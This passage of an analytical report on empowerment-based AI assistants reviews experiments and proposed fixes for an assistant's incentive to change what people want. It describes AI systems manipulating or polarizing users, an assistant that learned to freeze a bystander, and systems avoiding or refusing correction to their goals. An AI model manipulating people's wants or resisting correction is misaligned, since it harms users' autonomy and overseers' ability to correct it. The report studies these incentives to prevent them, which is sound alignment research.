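Conclusion (4), that an empowerment assistant has no incentive to change what people want, implies that a trained one will change people's wants only by accident. An experiment can test this only if the person's wants can change, the assistant can influence them, training takes the results into account, and the researchers measure what the person ends up wanting. None of the studies described here meets all four conditions. Most of them tested whether empowerment assistants are helpful, and they often are.

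### Blocks in a grid

Du and colleagues began with a simulated person who walks straight toward a goal square on a small grid. Heavy blocks trap the person in a corner or in the centre, and only the assistant can move them. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. Du and colleagues estimated the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements. They compared this empowerment assistant with one that infers the goal by updating the probability of each square on a list of candidates as the person moves.

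With the person trapped in the centre, the empowerment assistant succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person took 4.8 steps on average to reach the goal. The goal-inferring assistant also succeeded every time when it had two candidate goals and one was correct, and the person took only 2.57 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55 percent when neither candidate was correct, and to 50 percent when every square was a candidate. It failed by moving a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the block stayed there until time ran out.

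This is a good argument against relying on a poor guess about what someone wants. But the person's goal stays the same throughout each trial, and the assistant can only move blocks. A causal influence diagram of the grid has no arrow from the assistant's action to the person's goal, so neither assistant had an incentive to change that goal. The experiment therefore can't show whether empowerment is safer than goal inference in this respect (this report's inference).

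### People at the controls

In the lander study, 20 people each tried to land a simulated craft at a randomly placed site, while an assistant could override some of their commands. The assistant received the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 commands, but not the site's location. One version was rewarded only for the task, and the other also received a small bonus for empowerment, estimated with the variance proxy. Both trained with a simulated pilot for 500 episodes, then kept learning while each person played 50 episodes with each version.

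People landed successfully in 33 percent of episodes with the empowerment bonus and 17 percent without it. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the assistant made parts of the task easier, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7 compared with 5.55. They reported more control over the craft, but that difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

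This is the only study described here in which an empowerment assistant learned by trial and error from real people. Such training could in principle reveal an incentive to change them. If some way of flying had made players want to stay in the air and raised the score, the assistant could have learned to fly that way. But the game set where players should land, and the assistant could influence them only through the thrusters. Players may still have changed how they flew, or how much they cared about landing. Du and colleagues measured landings and players' opinions of the assistant, which would not show whether anyone's aims had changed (this report's inference).

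### A simulated cook

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tests effective empowerment on harder versions of the grid, with up to ten blocks. With two blocks, the new method eventually earned about as much reward as the older method from Du and colleagues, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it earned much more reward than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

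The paper's next experiment used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. The "human" cook was a program trained to imitate how people play. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
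| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment scored higher than reward inference in all three kitchens. But reward inference was a weak competitor, since the random assistant also beat it in two kitchens and nearly matched it in the third. In Cramped Room, effective empowerment scored 133 percent higher than reward inference but only 32 percent higher than the random assistant (own calculation).

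In Coordination Ring, the empowerment assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the cook's lead.

The cook chose actions by a fixed rule. The assistant could change what the cook did next by rearranging the kitchen, but it couldn't change the rule. Myers and colleagues say they will study a person who learns alongside the assistant, but they report no results. Even in that experiment, the person would have learned better ways to pursue a reward while the reward itself stayed the same (this report's inference). Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no real people, who may behave differently from the simulated ones.

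In another of their tests, an assistant that maximized only its immediate empowerment reward did far worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9. Foresight made the assistant more useful, but it also gives an assistant an incentive to influence which situations people choose to enter, as in the example of the family farm.

### Where a code suggestion stops

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to a coding assistant that suggests how a program might continue. Such assistants often begin with something useful and then write code that the programmer doesn't want. Their method, Empower, therefore trains the assistant to stop where the programmer is likely to have a real choice.

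To find this point, it takes a stored program, cuts it at a random place, and asks an untrained language model how likely the next stretch of text is. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Empower chooses the largest number of tokens, *i*, for which

−log₂ π̂(next *i* tokens | text so far) < η,

where π̂ is the model's probability and η is a threshold. The assistant then learns to suggest exactly those tokens. With η = 0.32, the whole suggestion must have a probability above about 80 percent. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.50. The first three together have a probability of 0.83, and adding the fourth lowers this to 0.41, so the suggestion stops after three (own example).

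Ellis and colleagues used this threshold with simulated programmers. For their study with people, they chose η = 4, which lets a suggestion continue until its probability falls to 1 in 16. The training data came from 4,138 competitive programming questions, each with one attempted solution. A language model wrote these solutions, although the method is intended for text written by people.

In the study, eighteen people each worked on one of two programming problems, first for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower. The other was the same language model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

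Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 percent) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. If people had no preference, a majority at least this large in its favour would occur with probability 0.015, or 0.03 if equally large majorities for the other assistant are also counted (own calculation). Participants accepted 8.08 percent of the Empower assistant's suggestions and 6.18 percent of the other's, a relative increase of 31 percent, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The Empower assistant made 38 percent fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted fewer of its suggestions overall, about 17 compared with 21 (own arithmetic).

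In simulations, a second language model played the programmer and attempted 554 problems. Ellis and colleagues reported that Empower raised this programmer's success rate by an average of 192 percent over an assistant fine-tuned on fixed-length pieces of the same stored programs. Of the three assistant models in their detailed results, only Llama-3.1-8B comes close to this figure, with increases of 151 to 191 percent depending on which model played the programmer and how long the pieces were. The increases for the other two range from 31 to 107 percent (own arithmetic). The largest increase was from 9.7 to 28.2 percent, but the same assistant model reached 17.0 percent with no extra training, so fine-tuning on fixed-length pieces had made it worse. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version omits the 192 percent figure but keeps the main results from the study with people.

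The programming problem determined what participants were trying to write, and the assistant didn't learn from them during the study. Ellis and colleagues also didn't compare Empower with an assistant trained on people's approval. The study is good evidence that programmers like shorter, more predictable suggestions, but it doesn't test whether an empowerment assistant would try to change what they want.

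### What training on stored text hides

Empower's training does not reveal any incentive to change programmers, because the assistant only learns to complete stored text. The rest of each program is already written, and nobody reads the assistant's suggestions during training, so the suggestions cannot change what anyone writes.

Even if some suggestions made programmers less predictable, and so raised their effective empowerment, the assistant's training would not favor those suggestions unless they happened to match the stored text. A more capable model trained the same way would not learn the incentive either (this report's inference).

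The stored data gives this protection only because it leaves out evidence about how suggestions change people. A log that recorded each suggestion and the user's later behaviour would contain that evidence. Carroll and colleagues showed with simulated recommender users that a system can learn how preferences shift from recorded interactions alone. An engineer who used such a log to train an assistant for long-term reward could reveal the incentive without live training.

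Training on live users could also reveal this incentive, and the direction of influence would depend on the score the assistant is trained to maximize. Suppose a programmer always repeats a step with a loop, though another technique, recursion, would work equally well. As with the settled coffee drinker, an assistant trained by trial and error on effective empowerment could gain by making the programmer waver between the two. An assistant trained on how often people accept its suggestions would have the opposite incentive, because it can more easily complete the code of someone who always prefers loops (own example).

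A company could create the second incentive without deciding to use reinforcement learning. It could release several versions of a coding assistant, keep the one with the highest acceptance rate, and retrain it on its users' code. As with recommenders, this selection would favour a version that had made its users' code more uniform, because uniform code is easier to predict (this report's inference).

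Ellis and colleagues give a practical reason to move in this direction. They want to measure help by whether the finished program works and how much the programmer had to read and write. They say that optimizing this measure directly would require either data from real interactions or an accurate model of people, both of which are hard to get.

### When somebody else is in the way

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied a different kind of harm. The experiments placed two simulated people, a *user* and a *bystander*, in a grid with an assistant trained to increase only the user's empowerment. Each person walks toward their own goal square, and when they reach it, a new goal appears at random on another open square. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal.

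Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's loss by comparing the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with that under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. A bystander with four equally likely moves, each leading to a different future, has 2 bits of empowerment. If the assistant arranges the grid so that all four moves lead to the same future, the bystander's empowerment falls to 0 (own example).

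In one layout, the assistant pushed a box that blocked the narrow hallway the bystander needed, though it could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. The researchers designed this layout to produce the problem. In the first version of the work, they varied the positions of its objects and goals to create 110 grids, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106. The four exceptions all had a goal in the hallway. In a broader set of automatically generated grids, the bystander lost empowerment in between 27 and 96 percent, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

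Another version of the grid let the assistant freeze the bystander for four steps. The assistant's training objective didn't include the bystander, but the assistant froze them more often as training continued, and more freezing was correlated with higher empowerment for the user. The assistant gained nothing from leaving the box in the hallway, so that blockage looks like an accident. The freezing looks more like a learned response to an incentive, although the correlation alone can't establish this (this report's interpretation).

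Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on *joint empowerment*, the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 grids where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals than with the original assistant, while the bystander reached more. The researchers doubt that the method would work well with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them could take.

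The simulated people's goals change, but mostly not because of the assistant. It may be able to influence them slightly by moving boxes, since new goals appear only on open squares. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether it used this influence. The simulated people otherwise follow fixed rules.

Their results do suggest another way in which empowerment can reward changing what someone wants. Suppose the user stands at a junction with three exits, and a bystander wants to go and stand in one of them. With all three exits open, the user has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits of capacity, but with one blocked they have only 1 bit. An assistant that talks the bystander out of going there gains 0.58 bits. This can happen even when the assistant makes a single decision and is scored on capacity, a case in which it has no incentive to change the wants of its *own* user. The diagram has the path

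assistant's action → what the bystander wants → where the bystander goes → what the user can do → score.

Freezing the bystander would have the same effect on the score. An assistant that could only talk would have to rely on persuasion (own extension).

### An experiment in which wants can change

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper on human power is theoretical and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper. They call for independent researchers to look for failures in their approach, including cases where training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of how people behave. They also want researchers to eventually test the approach with real people in large environments.

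Meanwhile, researchers could adapt the user-tampering simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, in which a recommender shows 30 articles to a user whose political interests can become more extreme. They could train four recommenders that differ only in their scores. The first would count clicks, and the second would estimate the user's current interests and score each article by them. The third and fourth would use effective and capacity-based empowerment, with the user's action being to click or not and the outcome being whether the article opens. (The design and predictions in the rest of this section are this report's own.)

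We can predict what each recommender would do with the moderate left-wing user, who initially clicks on 30 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of right-wing ones. As in the earlier calculation, we assume that showing the user eight right-wing articles raises the click rate on left-wing articles to 75 percent. We also assume that each of the eight multiplies that rate by the same factor, that the recommender knows the user's interests, and that later articles count as much as earlier ones.

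| Score | Total without polarizing | Best total | Right-wing articles shown first | Left-wing click rate afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 9.0 | 17.3 | 8 | 75% |
| Estimated current interests | 9.0 | 17.3 | 8 | 75% |
| Effective empowerment | 26.4 bits | 27.9 bits | 3 | 42% |
| Capacity-based empowerment | 30 bits | 30 bits | No preference | Varies |

The second row assumes that the estimate of the user's interests is accurate. The recommender scored on effective empowerment would also polarize the user, but it would stop much earlier. Whether the user clicks is most informative when the chance of a click is 50 percent, so raising the click rate adds little to the score near that point, and raising it much further would lower the score.

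The capacity-based recommender would gain nothing by changing the user, because anyone can either open an article or ignore it. This would be a weak test, since no choice in the simulation affects the user's later options. A second version could give each page one article from each of the three sources and let the recommender choose which to show most prominently. Users could read one article or none, a capacity of 2 bits per page. They could also subscribe to a single source and see only its articles from then on, which would reduce their capacity to 1 bit per page. The recommender would score 40 bits for someone who subscribed after 10 of 30 pages and 60 for someone who never did (leaving aside the option to subscribe). If people with strong preferences subscribed more often, the capacity-based recommender would gain by keeping users' preferences weak.

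To separate tampering from accidental influence, researchers could train each recommender twice, once on users whose interests can change and once on users whose interests are fixed. They would then test both versions on the same changeable users and compare the users' final interests. The version trained on fixed users can't have learned to influence anyone's interests, so its effects would be accidental. A consistent difference between the two versions would be evidence of tampering, even if the tampering made people less extreme. The capacity-based recommender trained on fixed users should choose articles at random, because nothing in that training would favour one article over another.

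The researchers should also repeat the experiment with the opposite rule of influence, in which seeing an article makes simulated users like that kind of article more. Otherwise a recommender might appear safe only because they didn't respond to the methods available to it.

A study with real people would need to last longer and ask them directly what they want. For research on disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues recommend user interviews and analysis across many conversations, because a single conversation can't show how effects accumulate. Both methods would suit a trial of an empowerment assistant that keeps learning from its users, if the researchers recorded what those users wanted before they first used it.

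## Ways to remove the incentive, and whether influence can be sorted into good and bad

If such a trial showed that an empowerment assistant was changing people to raise its score, its designers would need a way to remove the incentive. The known methods are for systems scored on reward, but most of them cut or penalize the causal path from a system's actions, through a person's wants, to its score, and an empowerment score can have that path too. To cut the path, designers usually have to model those wants, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

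### Scoring by a fixed reading of present wants

A system that evaluates the future by the goals it will have then can gain by changing those goals. One remedy is to have it use its current reward function to evaluate every future it simulates, including those in which someone has replaced that function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

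Whether this is enough depends on how the system predicts its own later behaviour. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks, and a user corrects the function if the system walks past them. A system that takes this correction into account predicts that it will later stop collecting rocks, which is a loss under its current goal, so it avoids the user. A system that *ignores time-inconsistency* plans as if its current goal would guide all its later actions. It gains nothing by avoiding the user or altering the reward settings, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

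*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) builds a similar indifference into the reward. The system predicts the reward it would get if it could refuse an update to its goal without penalty. That prediction sets its reward when it accepts the update, so it gains nothing by refusing. Simple systems learned to behave this way in two grid worlds.

Both methods deal with updates to a system's own goal. For people, *Agent Incentives* suggests learning a model of a person's preferences, freezing it, and using it to calculate the reward. Suppose an assistant checks each morning what the coffee drinker wants, orders the drink, and plans as if that preference will never change. It gains nothing by getting the person to switch to tea or stay with coffee. If the person comes to like tea anyway, the assistant will learn this at the next check and order tea (own example).

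But the guarantee from Everitt and colleagues requires the reward function to be *private*, meaning that it can affect the world only through the system's own actions. A person's wants usually don't meet this condition, though a computer program can, because people act on what they want. If the coffee drinker orders their own drink, even an assistant that ignores time-inconsistency gains by keeping them on coffee, as the assistant scored on their initial wants did (this report's inference).

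An assistant that maximizes an empowerment score can use a fixed reading of a person's wants to predict what they will do, though the score doesn't evaluate outcomes by those wants. In the farm example, the assistant would keep assuming an 80 percent chance of settling whatever it said to the person. It would expect 14 bits with or without persuasion, so the gain of 12 bits would disappear. For effective empowerment, the settled coffee drinker would count as settled whatever the assistant did, so making them waver would gain nothing. Repairing the coffee machine would still gain nothing. With a crowd split evenly between tea and coffee, the repair would keep its value of 0.10 bits and changing tastes would have none (own calculation).

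With this repair, a designer who chose empowerment because wants are hard to infer has to infer them after all to get the 80 percent figure. Mistakes probably do less harm here, though. A reward-inferring assistant with a wrong estimate works toward the wrong goal, while an empowerment assistant with a wrong forecast improves the farm for someone who was going to leave it (this report's inference). Heitzig and Potham's robot avoids even this estimate by averaging over possible goals, but the resulting forecast doesn't describe any particular person.

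### Deleting the gain that runs through the mind

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general fix. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train the system on the part of its effect that doesn't pass through the delicate state, rather than trying to specify which beliefs are good.

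Let Z be the person's wants. An ordinary score for an action *a* uses Z*ₐ*, the wants the person would have after that action. A *path-specific objective* uses the wants they would have had after some default action *ā*:

ordinary score: U(a, Zₐ)

path-specific score: U(a, Z_ā)

Everything else responds to the action as usual. Since Z_ā doesn't depend on *a*, the diagram has no path from the action through the person's wants to the score. By the graph test, the system has no instrumental control incentive on those wants.

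In a small demonstration, a robot must reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path scores 1 and the short path scores 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the score as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path. An assistant built like this would not set out to change someone's mind, but it would make use of a change that had already happened (this report's inference).

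The designer can choose the default in three ways. A *policy baseline* simulates how the person's wants would develop under a policy the designer trusts. A *state baseline* uses a rule for how such wants usually develop. A *fixed state* keeps the wants the person has now. Farquhar and colleagues show that the frozen preference model is a case of this.

For a reward-inferring assistant, a path-specific score goes further than the frozen reading did in the coffee drinker example. It uses the person's default wants both to predict their requests and to judge the drinks. If the person would have drifted to tea anyway, a policy baseline includes that drift, so the assistant gains nothing by preventing it (own application).

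The result for an empowerment assistant depends heavily on what the designer counts as delicate. The table uses the farm example again, including the first period in which the person has the choice. It adds an assistant that raises the number of outcomes available in each period of farm life from 2 to 4. "Route" means whether the person ends up on the farm or stays free.

| What the assistant does | Ordinary score | Wants held at default | Wants and route held at default |
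|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Persuades completely | 28 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Blocks the choice | 27 | 27 | 12.6 |
| Makes farm life more varied | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |

(The figures are in bits and were calculated for this report.)

Holding only the wants at their default removes the gain from persuasion but makes blocking the best option. The assistant would let another buyer take the farm while the person still wanted it. Holding the route fixed as well removes both gains, and the helpful action then scores highest. The drawback is that the assistant gets little reward for helping people go somewhere new. If someone is stuck on a farm and longs to leave, it gets some reward for giving them the choice, but none for the wider life that follows.

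Path-specific scores also require a lot of knowledge. Nobody can observe a person who has heard the assistant's advice but has the wants of someone who never heard it. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't in general identify such effects beyond a single step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. An assistant that learns only from the situations real people enter can't calculate this score, because the assistant has already affected what those people want (this report's inference).

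### When side effects do the damage

Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it at random or uses it as a mallet.

They tested their method on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. The outer loop compared recommenders by how well they would have predicted clicks if users' interests had followed the default. With each of the three defaults, interests drifted less than under ordinary selection, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it.

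Interests drifted under every method, even when recommendations were completely random. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, and in this simulation repetition is enough to change their interests. One example can prove that people's wants are unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues expect stability to be hard to prove, because it is a matter of degree and depends on the facts of each case. They give the example of a user who is radicalized by the content that is most interesting to them under their current worldview.

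Premise (1) of the argument for empowerment fails here because the best policy can change a person's wants as a side effect even when the score doesn't depend on those wants. Carroll and colleagues' broader definition counts this as an incentive, as in the case of Derek, the would-be poet, whose later wants never enter the score. The equivalent for empowerment is the painkiller that adds one walking destination and dulls the patient's affection for friends. The gain of 0.014 bits comes from the extra destination, not the change in affection, so a path-specific score doesn't remove it (this report's application).

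### Comparing with a person the assistant left alone

A designer who wants to prevent side effects has to give the system a reason to avoid them. In *Formal (Faux) Corrigibility* (2024), Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a stopgap that penalizes any difference between the person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. A *corrigible* AI lets people correct it or shut it down. According to a review, *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), Harms's equation makes corrigibility the product of empowerment and low impact.

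The penalty must outweigh the gain. Suppose an empowerment assistant can use persuasion to lower the chance of settling from 80 to 20 percent, which raises its score from 14 to 26 bits. If the designer multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1, that factor must be below 14/26, or about 0.54, to deter persuasion. This threshold is the same for every discount factor γ. If the designer subtracts a penalty instead, it must exceed 0.2 bits for each percentage point of influence when γ is 0.9, and 2 bits when γ is 0.99 (own calculation). A designer who made the assistant more far-sighted without raising the subtracted penalty could bring the incentive back.

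Harms's comparison also covers the painkiller, because a tiny penalty for lost affection outweighs 0.014 bits. But it discourages good influence in the same way. Harms concedes it would keep an AI from talking about the history of philosophy, and says he doesn't know a better formalism. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he said that essentially no empirical work had tested his wider proposal.

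The comparison also gives the assistant a reason to reverse changes. Suppose it takes the coffee drinker to a tea ceremony, at their request, and they come home loving tea. They would not have gone without the assistant, so it can now reduce its penalty by persuading them to prefer coffee again (own example). Harms accepts something like this, since he thinks the AI might tell someone a moving story if the story offset another pressure and brought them closer to the values they would have had without the AI.

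A related method uses the comparison to choose what to reward instead of what to penalize. Everitt and colleagues describe a system scored by the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going straight to the user and staying there. The system can't gain by corrupting the user's correction, because its score depends on the correction the user would have made under the safe policy. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy. If a user changed their mind because of a fact the assistant had discovered, the assistant might still serve the old want (this report's inference).

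A commenter on a 2026 post by Steven Byrnes outlined an idea from the Alignment Research Center that uses many baselines instead of one. Before acting, the AI considers the future selves the person could become after each action it might take, and it acts only if those selves, taken together, approve. An irresistible advertisement for paperclips would win over the self who saw it, but most of the other selves would not have seen it and would object. The result depends on how the designer weights the selves. If a single experience could shift someone's concern from dogs to cats, and selves with and without the experience got equal weight, the person might move about halfway toward caring about cats. The commenter expected the method to fail with extremely capable systems.

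### Why Byrnes thinks nobody can draw the line

Harms would prefer to penalize only bad influence. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to define it. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. What people want in the long run is partly undecided, and other people and AI systems can change it.
2. True information can change it too, so honesty is not enough to separate good influence from bad.
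3. No known definition separates counsel from manipulation.
4. Empowerment doesn't provide one.
5. So designers can't rely on such a definition to keep a powerful AI from manipulating people.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Byrnes thinks that people ordinarily separate good influence from bad by tracing an action back to someone's free will, which they imagine has no cause of its own. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the action seems to originate in Bob's will. But decisions do have causes, including hunger, upbringing and conversation. The better an AI can predict a person, the fewer of that person's decisions will look uncaused, and the less this test will restrain the AI. People also tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they dislike. Byrnes points out that books on the subject use "influence" rather than "manipulate"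 in their titles, as in *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

Byrnes then looks for a better definition, which might describe an agent as a thing whose ends are easier to predict than its means, like a person who reaches for a mug unpredictably but reliably ends up drinking. But a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still pass this test if they pursued paperclips cleverly. Minimizing the AI's impact doesn't separate good influence from bad, because good advice can also have large effects. Game theory generally takes people's final goals as given. A designer could ask what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection, but Byrnes doubts that this question has a definite answer, and he has no method for training an AI to care about it.

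In step 4, Byrnes discusses the ordinary idea of empowerment, in which a person's free will achieves whatever it wants. The measure in bits doesn't rely on free will, but it still can't sort good influence from bad, because it can give an accurate warning and a lie the same score. If both lower the chance of settling from 80 to 20 percent, the assistant gains 12 bits either way (this report's application of the measure).

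### An assistant with no stake in the answer

Byrnes takes more seriously the proposal that the AI should inform people but have no preference about what they end up wanting. This comes close to a path-specific objective, and it doesn't require sorting influence into good and bad. He agrees that it fits ordinary intuitions well but objects that it would make the AI less useful. He wants AI to explain new and unintuitive facts, especially about AI safety, and he thinks a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands. Since beliefs and wants are entangled, an AI that plans how to change someone's beliefs is also planning to change what they want.

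The entanglement matters in the farm example. If the designer treats the person's wants as delicate but not their beliefs, the assistant still gains by telling them every true fact against farming and none in its favour. If the designer treats beliefs as delicate too, the assistant loses this incentive, but it also has less reason to tell the person anything (own extension).

One commenter suggested an intermediate rule in which the AI would try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments it had found, but not try to influence their conclusion. Another rule would let an AI shape beliefs only in permitted ways, mostly by answering the question at hand without regard to later consequences. Both rules would discourage the one-sided briefing about the farm if someone could check which facts the assistant had left out.

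Byrnes's objection is strongest for an AI whose main job is to explain things. An assistant that stocks a kitchen or opens doors would be hampered much less by having no incentive to influence what people want. His argument is therefore strong against a rule that forbids manipulation, but weaker against removing the gain from influence altogether (this report's judgement).

### The replies, and his answers

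Harms replied that Byrnes had overstated how much the do-nothing comparison forbids. An AI could tell him that a shop was closed, because this would change his plan but not his *terminal values*, the things he wants for their own sake. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. In another of his examples, he was driving home through a small town and learned that an accident had closed the road. He took a detour, but his reasons for wanting to be home did not change.

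Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the point, but he still couldn't use the distinction because his ideas for giving goals to a brain-like AI seem to work only for simple, concrete goals. Harms's reply also doesn't refute step 2. The stories about pigs could all be true, and Harms said that he worries about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of facts. Harms's penalty also wouldn't apply to the one-sided briefing about the farm, since the briefing changes only the person's plan (this report's inference).

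Other commenters argued that many cases of influence are clearly good or bad, even if the boundary between them is unclear. People can consent to being influenced, as they do in therapy or coaching, and can sometimes say beforehand which changes they would welcome. Another commenter doubted that the clear cases are typical, because some people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel that they were manipulated. On this view, consent is a prediction about whether the changes will turn out well, and it doesn't cover everything the therapist might do.

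A similar proposal relies on the user's judgement. A user could tell the AI not to do anything they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. If the AI admitted that it kept making futures full of pink ponies sound appealing, the user could tell it to stop. A sceptic replied that an AI which really wanted ponies might steer the user away from ever asking. Byrnes anticipates this proposal in his post and raises a similar worry. Human judgement and culture can change, so an AI with its own aims might gradually shift the standard by which people judge it. He says he is unsure how serious this problem is.

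Asking for consent doesn't remove an empowerment assistant's incentive to change what people want. If persuading someone is worth 12 bits, persuading them to agree to be persuaded is worth almost as much. Asking for consent therefore works best once another repair has removed the gain from persuasion. It also requires the assistant to learn one preference: how the person wishes to be influenced (this report's inference).

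Several commenters objected to the argument's use of free will. One noted that control theory can describe a system as controlling for something when it pushes an error signal toward zero, which involves no uncaused will. Another defined deception as a case where one party spreads falsehoods or partial truths, and the other predictably forms false beliefs and acts on them in a way that serves the first party. Byrnes agreed that precise ideas can overlap with the vague ones. He said he had used free will to show why a definition might not exist, and that his case rests mainly on the failure of the candidate definitions he reviewed. The commenter's definition of deception would cover a chatbot's false booking confirmation, but not a person changing their mind because of a full and accurate account.

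Another commenter called it counsel to persuade someone for their own good, and manipulation to persuade them for your own good at their expense. This test gives an odd result for an assistant that aims only to empower the user. If the designer equates the user's good with empowerment, talking the user out of having a farm or a child will always count as counsel (this report's inference).

A more promising but less complete reply is to judge a change by whether people trust the process that causes it. People are usually willing to defer to their later opinions because they expect them to be better informed, but not to opinions they would form while drunk or after being deceived. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more. The commenter who proposed this test calls a change *legitimate* if the person would defer to its result, but expects a full account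 of legitimacy to be as complex as human values. A designer who used the test would again need a detailed model of what people want.

### Governing how wants form

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the same facts as Byrnes but treats influence as normal. On this view, people form preferences partly through using tools, talking to others and making choices, so no assistant can avoid affecting them. The task is to decide how much influence to allow, and under what conditions. The system maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five requirements:

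- *Inner coherence*: it should not create too much conflict between someone's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of the period, the person should not regret how things went.
- *Bounded influence*: their preferences should not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors that affect their preferences should not be expected to grow.
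- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

For bounded influence, let Δₜ be the distance at time *t* between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. The designer sets a limit for each step and a total budget:

Δₜ ≤ δ for every *t*, and ΣΔₜ ≤ B.

The baseline can be something other than inaction. For a system that teaches, it could be the influence of a human tutor. A person could then learn from the assistant without every change in the person counting against the assistant.

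A budget limits the incentive but doesn't remove it. If the budget lets the farm assistant lower the chance of settling by 10 percentage points, the assistant can still gain 2 bits by using the full budget. Among 1,000 people with the same choice, about 100 fewer would settle, though nobody's chance had moved by more than the limit. The formula can also miss large changes, because it compares *expected* preferences. If preferences are scored from −1 to 1, an assistant that is equally likely to push a centrist to either extreme leaves the expected value at 0 (own calculation).

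Some of the other requirements would rule out changes that a budget allows, but each has gaps. Alice passes the test of reflective endorsement because she ends up sincerely satisfied with her fast food. The rule against growing factual errors would forbid a lie about the farm but might allow a one-sided selection of truths. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the distance measures, limits and baselines for later work. It also acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when a person's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Choosing among these settings requires judging which changes are improvements, so the framework makes Byrnes's problem explicit but doesn't solve it.

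### Which assistant each repair serves

Path-specific scoring works for both reward-inferring and empowerment assistants if the designer can simulate the person. A reward-inferring assistant already has a model of what the person wants, but the designer must add a forecast of how those wants would have developed. For an empowerment assistant, the designer must add the whole model and also keep the assistant from gaining by blocking people's choices. Using a fixed reading of present wants takes less work. This works well for an empowerment score if the reading is used only to predict behaviour. If a reward-inferring assistant uses it only to judge outcomes, the assistant still has an incentive to keep people's wants from changing.

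The do-nothing penalty and the influence budget also apply to both, and they are the only repairs here that discourage side effects. But they require the most knowledge of the person, and they suppress some good influence along with the bad.

Two of the repairs each work for only one kind of assistant. Scoring by the reward function the system would have learned under a safe policy helps only an assistant that learns a reward function. Averaging over all the goals a person might have helps only an empowerment assistant, because a reward-inferring assistant has to find out which goal the person actually has. Averaging is also the only repair that keeps the original promise of empowerment, which is to help people without estimating what they want. It protects them only as long as the assistant's forecast leaves out what they actually want.

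*Constructive Alignment* proposes that requirements should grow with a system's influence. A fixed model of someone's tastes may be enough for an assistant that only orders drinks, because an out-of-date model would do little harm. An assistant that talks to the same person every day about work and family can do far more damage, so it would be reasonable to accept a penalty that also discourages some good advice (this report's judgement).
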